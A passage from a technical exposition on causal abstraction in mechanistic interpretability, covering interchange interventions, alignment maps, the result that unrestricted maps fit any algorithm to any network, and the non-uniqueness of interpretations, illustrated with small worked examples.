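In the algorithm, S is 9 for the source and z is 3 for the base, so the swap should give 12. The network also outputs 12 when h₁ and h₂ are swapped together. The last row refutes the rival hypothesis that h₁ alone holds S.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, it equals ordinary accuracy.

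Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that exactly matches an algorithm for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 81³ = 531,441 with two. The team verified by computer that the network matches the algorithm under all these interventions. For networks of realistic size, researchers have to test a sample of the swaps.

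### Sets of states from the inverse map

The counterpart of γ is the inverse of τ, which returns a set, as γ does in program analysis. For S = 3, the set contains every pair (h₁, h₂) with h₁ + h₂ = 6, but the inputs produce only (3, 3), (4, 2), (5, 1) and (6, 0).

Such a set may be infeasible to compute in a large network. Palumbo and colleagues instead use one constructed vector per description. Geiger and colleagues define τ only on inner activations that some input produces, and they obtain members of the set by running the network on source inputs. This avoids describing the whole set and ensures that the network computes every inserted value. The combination of values can still be one that no permitted input produces, as (14, 4, 3) would be if the permitted inputs never paired x = 4 and y = 5 with z = 3.

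This definition of τ fails if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the algorithm's variable, because τ would have to map those activations to two values. The proposed abstraction is then false.

Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction, with τ and τ⁻¹ as the Galois connection. Their condition is an equality, so this is true only of complete abstractions. An analysis that is sound but not complete, such as interval bounds on the copy-and-subtract program, satisfies only an inclusion, so it is not a case of constructive abstraction.

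Redwood Research's causal scrubbing also draws replacements from real runs, but it keeps the algorithm's variable fixed. For the base (1, 2, 3), where S = 3, it might take h₁ and h₂ from the input (3, 0, 8), which also has S = 3. Both activations become 3, and the output is still 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6. Connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive values from random inputs. The score is the share of its performance that the network keeps. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the method never intervenes on the algorithm, so it tests whether the network treats all members of a class alike, but not whether moving to another class changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

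### Composing causal abstractions

Causal abstractions compose in the same way as stacked Galois connections. Suppose that τ₁ and ω₁ connect a network N with an algorithm A, and τ₂ and ω₂ connect A with a coarser algorithm B. Then

τ₂(τ₁(N(i))) = τ₂(A(ω₁(i))) = B(ω₂(ω₁(i))).

Each equality uses one of the two abstractions. A coarser algorithm for addition could record only whether S, z and the output are even or odd. In the swap above, S = 9 and z = 3 are both odd, so this algorithm predicts an even output, which matches the network's output of 12.

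When matches are approximate, their error rates add in the worst case, as they do for the components of the 2-SAT interpretation. If the network disagrees with A after 5% of interventions, and A disagrees with B after 3% of the corresponding ones, the network disagrees with B after at most 8%. The 3% must be measured on the interventions that ω₁ produces, since A and B may agree less often on others.

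Geiger and colleagues also prove that every alignment between the variables of two models is a composition of three operations. One drops variables, one merges several variables into a single variable, and one merges values of a variable. Undoing any of them refines the abstraction. They illustrate the operations on a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers a and b:

d₁ = ReLU(a − b), d₂ = ReLU(b − a), d₃ = ReLU(a + b), output = ½(d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

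1. Dropping d₃ leaves ½(d₁ + d₂ + a + b), so the inputs now affect the output directly.
2. Merging d₁ and d₂ makes them a single variable D, whose value is a pair of numbers.
3. Merging the values of D keeps only the answer to "Is a at least b?" The output is then a if the answer is yes and b if it is no.

The final model is easy to read and gives the right answer on every input, but it fails an interchange intervention. With (1, 2) as the base and (7, 2) as the source, the intervention changes D from (0, 1) to (5, 0), and the network returns ½(5 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 4. The final model receives "yes" and returns a, which is 1. Geiger and colleagues present every step as a constructive abstraction, but the third holds only if nobody intervenes on D, because the network uses the size of the difference as well as its sign. The model from the second step keeps the size and correctly predicts 4.

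### Variables spread over several neurons

Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of neurons for each concept, but networks often represent several concepts in the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the analyst first rewrite the activations in new coordinates. This map, which Sutter and colleagues call the alignment map φ, must be invertible. The analyst applies φ, swaps some of the new coordinates, and applies φ⁻¹ before the network continues. A sparse autoencoder would provide such a map if its reconstructions were perfect.

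The usual method for finding φ is distributed alignment search, which restricts φ to an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the activation space without stretching it. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

Which algorithms fit a network depends on how much freedom φ has. Consider a rival algorithm for the adding network that computes T = y + z and then returns x + T. No grouping of h₁, h₂ and h₃ supports it, because h₁ mixes x with y. But the invertible linear map that replaces h₁ with h₁ − h₂ gives the coordinates 2y, x and z. Taking 2y and z from the source (4, 5, 6) and x from the base (1, 2, 3) sets h₁, h₂ and h₃ to 11, 1 and 6, so the network outputs 5.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 12. The rival algorithm gives the same value, 1 + 11 = 12.

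An orthogonal map can't turn y + z and x into separate coordinates, because the weights that compute them from the neurons, (½, −½, 1) and (0, 1, 0) respectively, aren't perpendicular. So only S = x + y fits if the map must be orthogonal, but T = y + z fits equally well if any invertible linear map is allowed.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions.

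1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that they can form a list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in a suitable layer, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
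5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual runs, including runs with earlier swaps. These are the interventions that researchers use in practice.

The proof hides a table of answers in φ. Suppose someone claims that the adding network first computes M = max(x, y) and then returns M + min(x, y) + z. The network never compares x with y, but the following construction makes the claim true.

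1. Let φ turn each activation vector from an ordinary run into coordinates that each identify the whole input. This is possible because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers.
2. Assign the first coordinate to M. Since it identifies x and y, M can be computed from it.
3. Swap that coordinate. It now identifies the source (4, 5, 6), while the others identify the base (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run gives this mixture. The claimed algorithm would return 5 + 1 + 3 = 9.
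4. Let φ⁻¹ send the mixture to an activation vector that no run has used and from which the network outputs 9, such as (0.2, 1.8, 8).

Repeating the last two steps for every mixture makes the match perfect. The mixtures are countable, so unused vectors never run out. Sutter and colleagues compare the result to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

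The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption, which they prove holds almost surely for transformers with random weights and exact arithmetic. The theorem does not apply to a network that discards information. For example, if the hidden layer of an adding network holds only x + y and z, no φ can make it compute y + z first, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations but different values of y + z.

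### Untrained language models

To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. Their main test on language models used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. They tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models.

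With random weights, models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although none of them could do the task. After training, the two smallest models still failed the task, and the algorithm could still be aligned with them, but less accurately than before.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the results at different steps depended on the kind of map.

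| Alignment map | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | roughly follows the model's own performance, and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training advances |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | near perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 8 layers | near perfect throughout, including before training |

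These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so φ⁻¹ restores the original activations and an untrained model gives its usual wrong answer whatever φ is. The perfect score must therefore come from swaps that do change the activations. In those cases φ, which was trained on the algorithm's answers, can make the model produce an answer it would not give without the intervention. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy as well would reveal the mismatch.

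On hierarchical equality, the most flexible maps exceeded 80% on small networks with random weights. In trained networks, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests that the relevant variables are easiest to find in early layers. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. An algorithm that copies the first object into its inner variable stayed near 50% with all types of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks, because the activations seem to identify the first object.

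### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the maps still doesn't guarantee a unique interpretation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two bits is 1. The team followed two common interpretation strategies and tested whether each stage gave a unique result.

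| Strategy | Stage | Criterion | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | circuit | gives the network's answer on every input | no |
| | interpretation | its logic gates match the neurons' activations | no |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | algorithm | interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | no |
| | location | interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | no |

For the second strategy the team tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both fitted perfectly, each in several places.

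An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. For bits a and b, let

s = ReLU(a + b), t = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = s − 2t.

| a, b | s | t | Output | Is s above 0? | Is s exactly 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |

Neuron t is on when both bits are 1. Neuron s could mean "at least one bit is 1" or "exactly one bit is 1". Under either reading, "s and not t" gives the right answer on every input, and the diagram commutes.

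An intervention distinguishes the readings "at least one" and "exactly one". With (0, 0) as the base and s taken from (1, 1), the activations are s = 2 and t = 0, and the output is 2, which counts as true because it is above ½. The reading "at least one" predicts this result, while "exactly one" predicts false. Interventions thus rule out some interpretations that ordinary runs allow.

Constructive abstraction can allow several interpretations of the same network, even without a change of coordinates. Suppose an adding network has three hidden neurons that hold x, y and z, and its output is their sum. Any of the pairs {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z} can serve as the group for an intermediate sum, and every swap of a group's values between inputs gives the predicted result. Three different algorithms are therefore constructive abstractions of this network, although it adds all three numbers at once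 and never computes an intermediate sum.

### Restricting the maps

The most direct response to the non-linear result is to limit φ, much as Jenner and Palumbo and colleagues wanted to limit α. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they advise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to set that balance. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, where a powerful classifier may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

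Geiger and colleagues are wary of building linearity into the theory because some networks use nonlinear representations. Simple recurrent networks, for example, can store sequences in layers that no linear map separates. They prefer to leave the choice of coordinates open and treat each choice as an empirical hypothesis. The theorem makes such hypotheses hard to test, because when φ can be chosen freely, a perfect intervention score for one algorithm doesn't rule out any other.

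The results on the 410-million-parameter model favour linear maps, whose accuracy rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are preferable but say they can't justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

### Testing the map on new cases

Analysts can also require φ to generalise, because an answer table is useless for inputs it doesn't contain. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, their nonlinear map failed on the new names. A map that had found a general representation of word order should have worked for any names.

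Splitting the data at random would have missed the failure, because the same kind of map had scored perfectly on new sentences with familiar names. An analyst has to hold out values of something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names here. In the adding network, one could fit φ on numbers below 50 and test it on larger ones. The table for max(x, y) would have no entries for the larger numbers, while the linear reading of S would still be exact.

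Generalisation doesn't make an interpretation unique. In the network whose neurons hold x, y and z, all three intermediate sums work for numbers of any size.

### Treating equivalent interpretations as one

Some competing interpretations may differ only in wording. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this principle to test whether two networks share an interpretation, without having to state what it is.

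The method creates variants of each of the two networks by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then compares activations using a distance that is small if a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's and back. The score, called congruity, is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 1 if this is true only half the time, which means the comparison can't tell the two networks apart.

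Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose interpretation they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 transformers for each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

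The next experiment compared language models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. If the scores are reliable, an analyst could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, a model more than 17 times larger.

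The method still depends on choices that a unique interpretation was supposed to settle. It needs a circuit to determine which components it may change, and Méloux and colleagues found that circuits aren't unique. Its distance between activations also allows only linear maps, so it may treat two networks as different when they compute the same thing with different nonlinear encodings.

Two interpretations can fit the same network without being equivalent. A network whose hidden layer has separate neurons for x, y and z implements both (x + y) + z and x + (y + z). These algorithms aren't equivalent, because a network whose hidden layer holds only x + y and z can implement the first but not the second.

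Méloux and colleagues therefore also consider no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, only that it predict the network's behaviour or help control it. Program analysts already work this way, because a proof needs only one valid abstraction, however many others exist. Parity and the remainder after division by 3 both commute for the six-state counter, and analysts do not ask which of them the counter really computes. But a perfect score for an algorithm that adds x and y before adding z does not establish that the network adds in that order, because algorithms that use other orders may score just as well.
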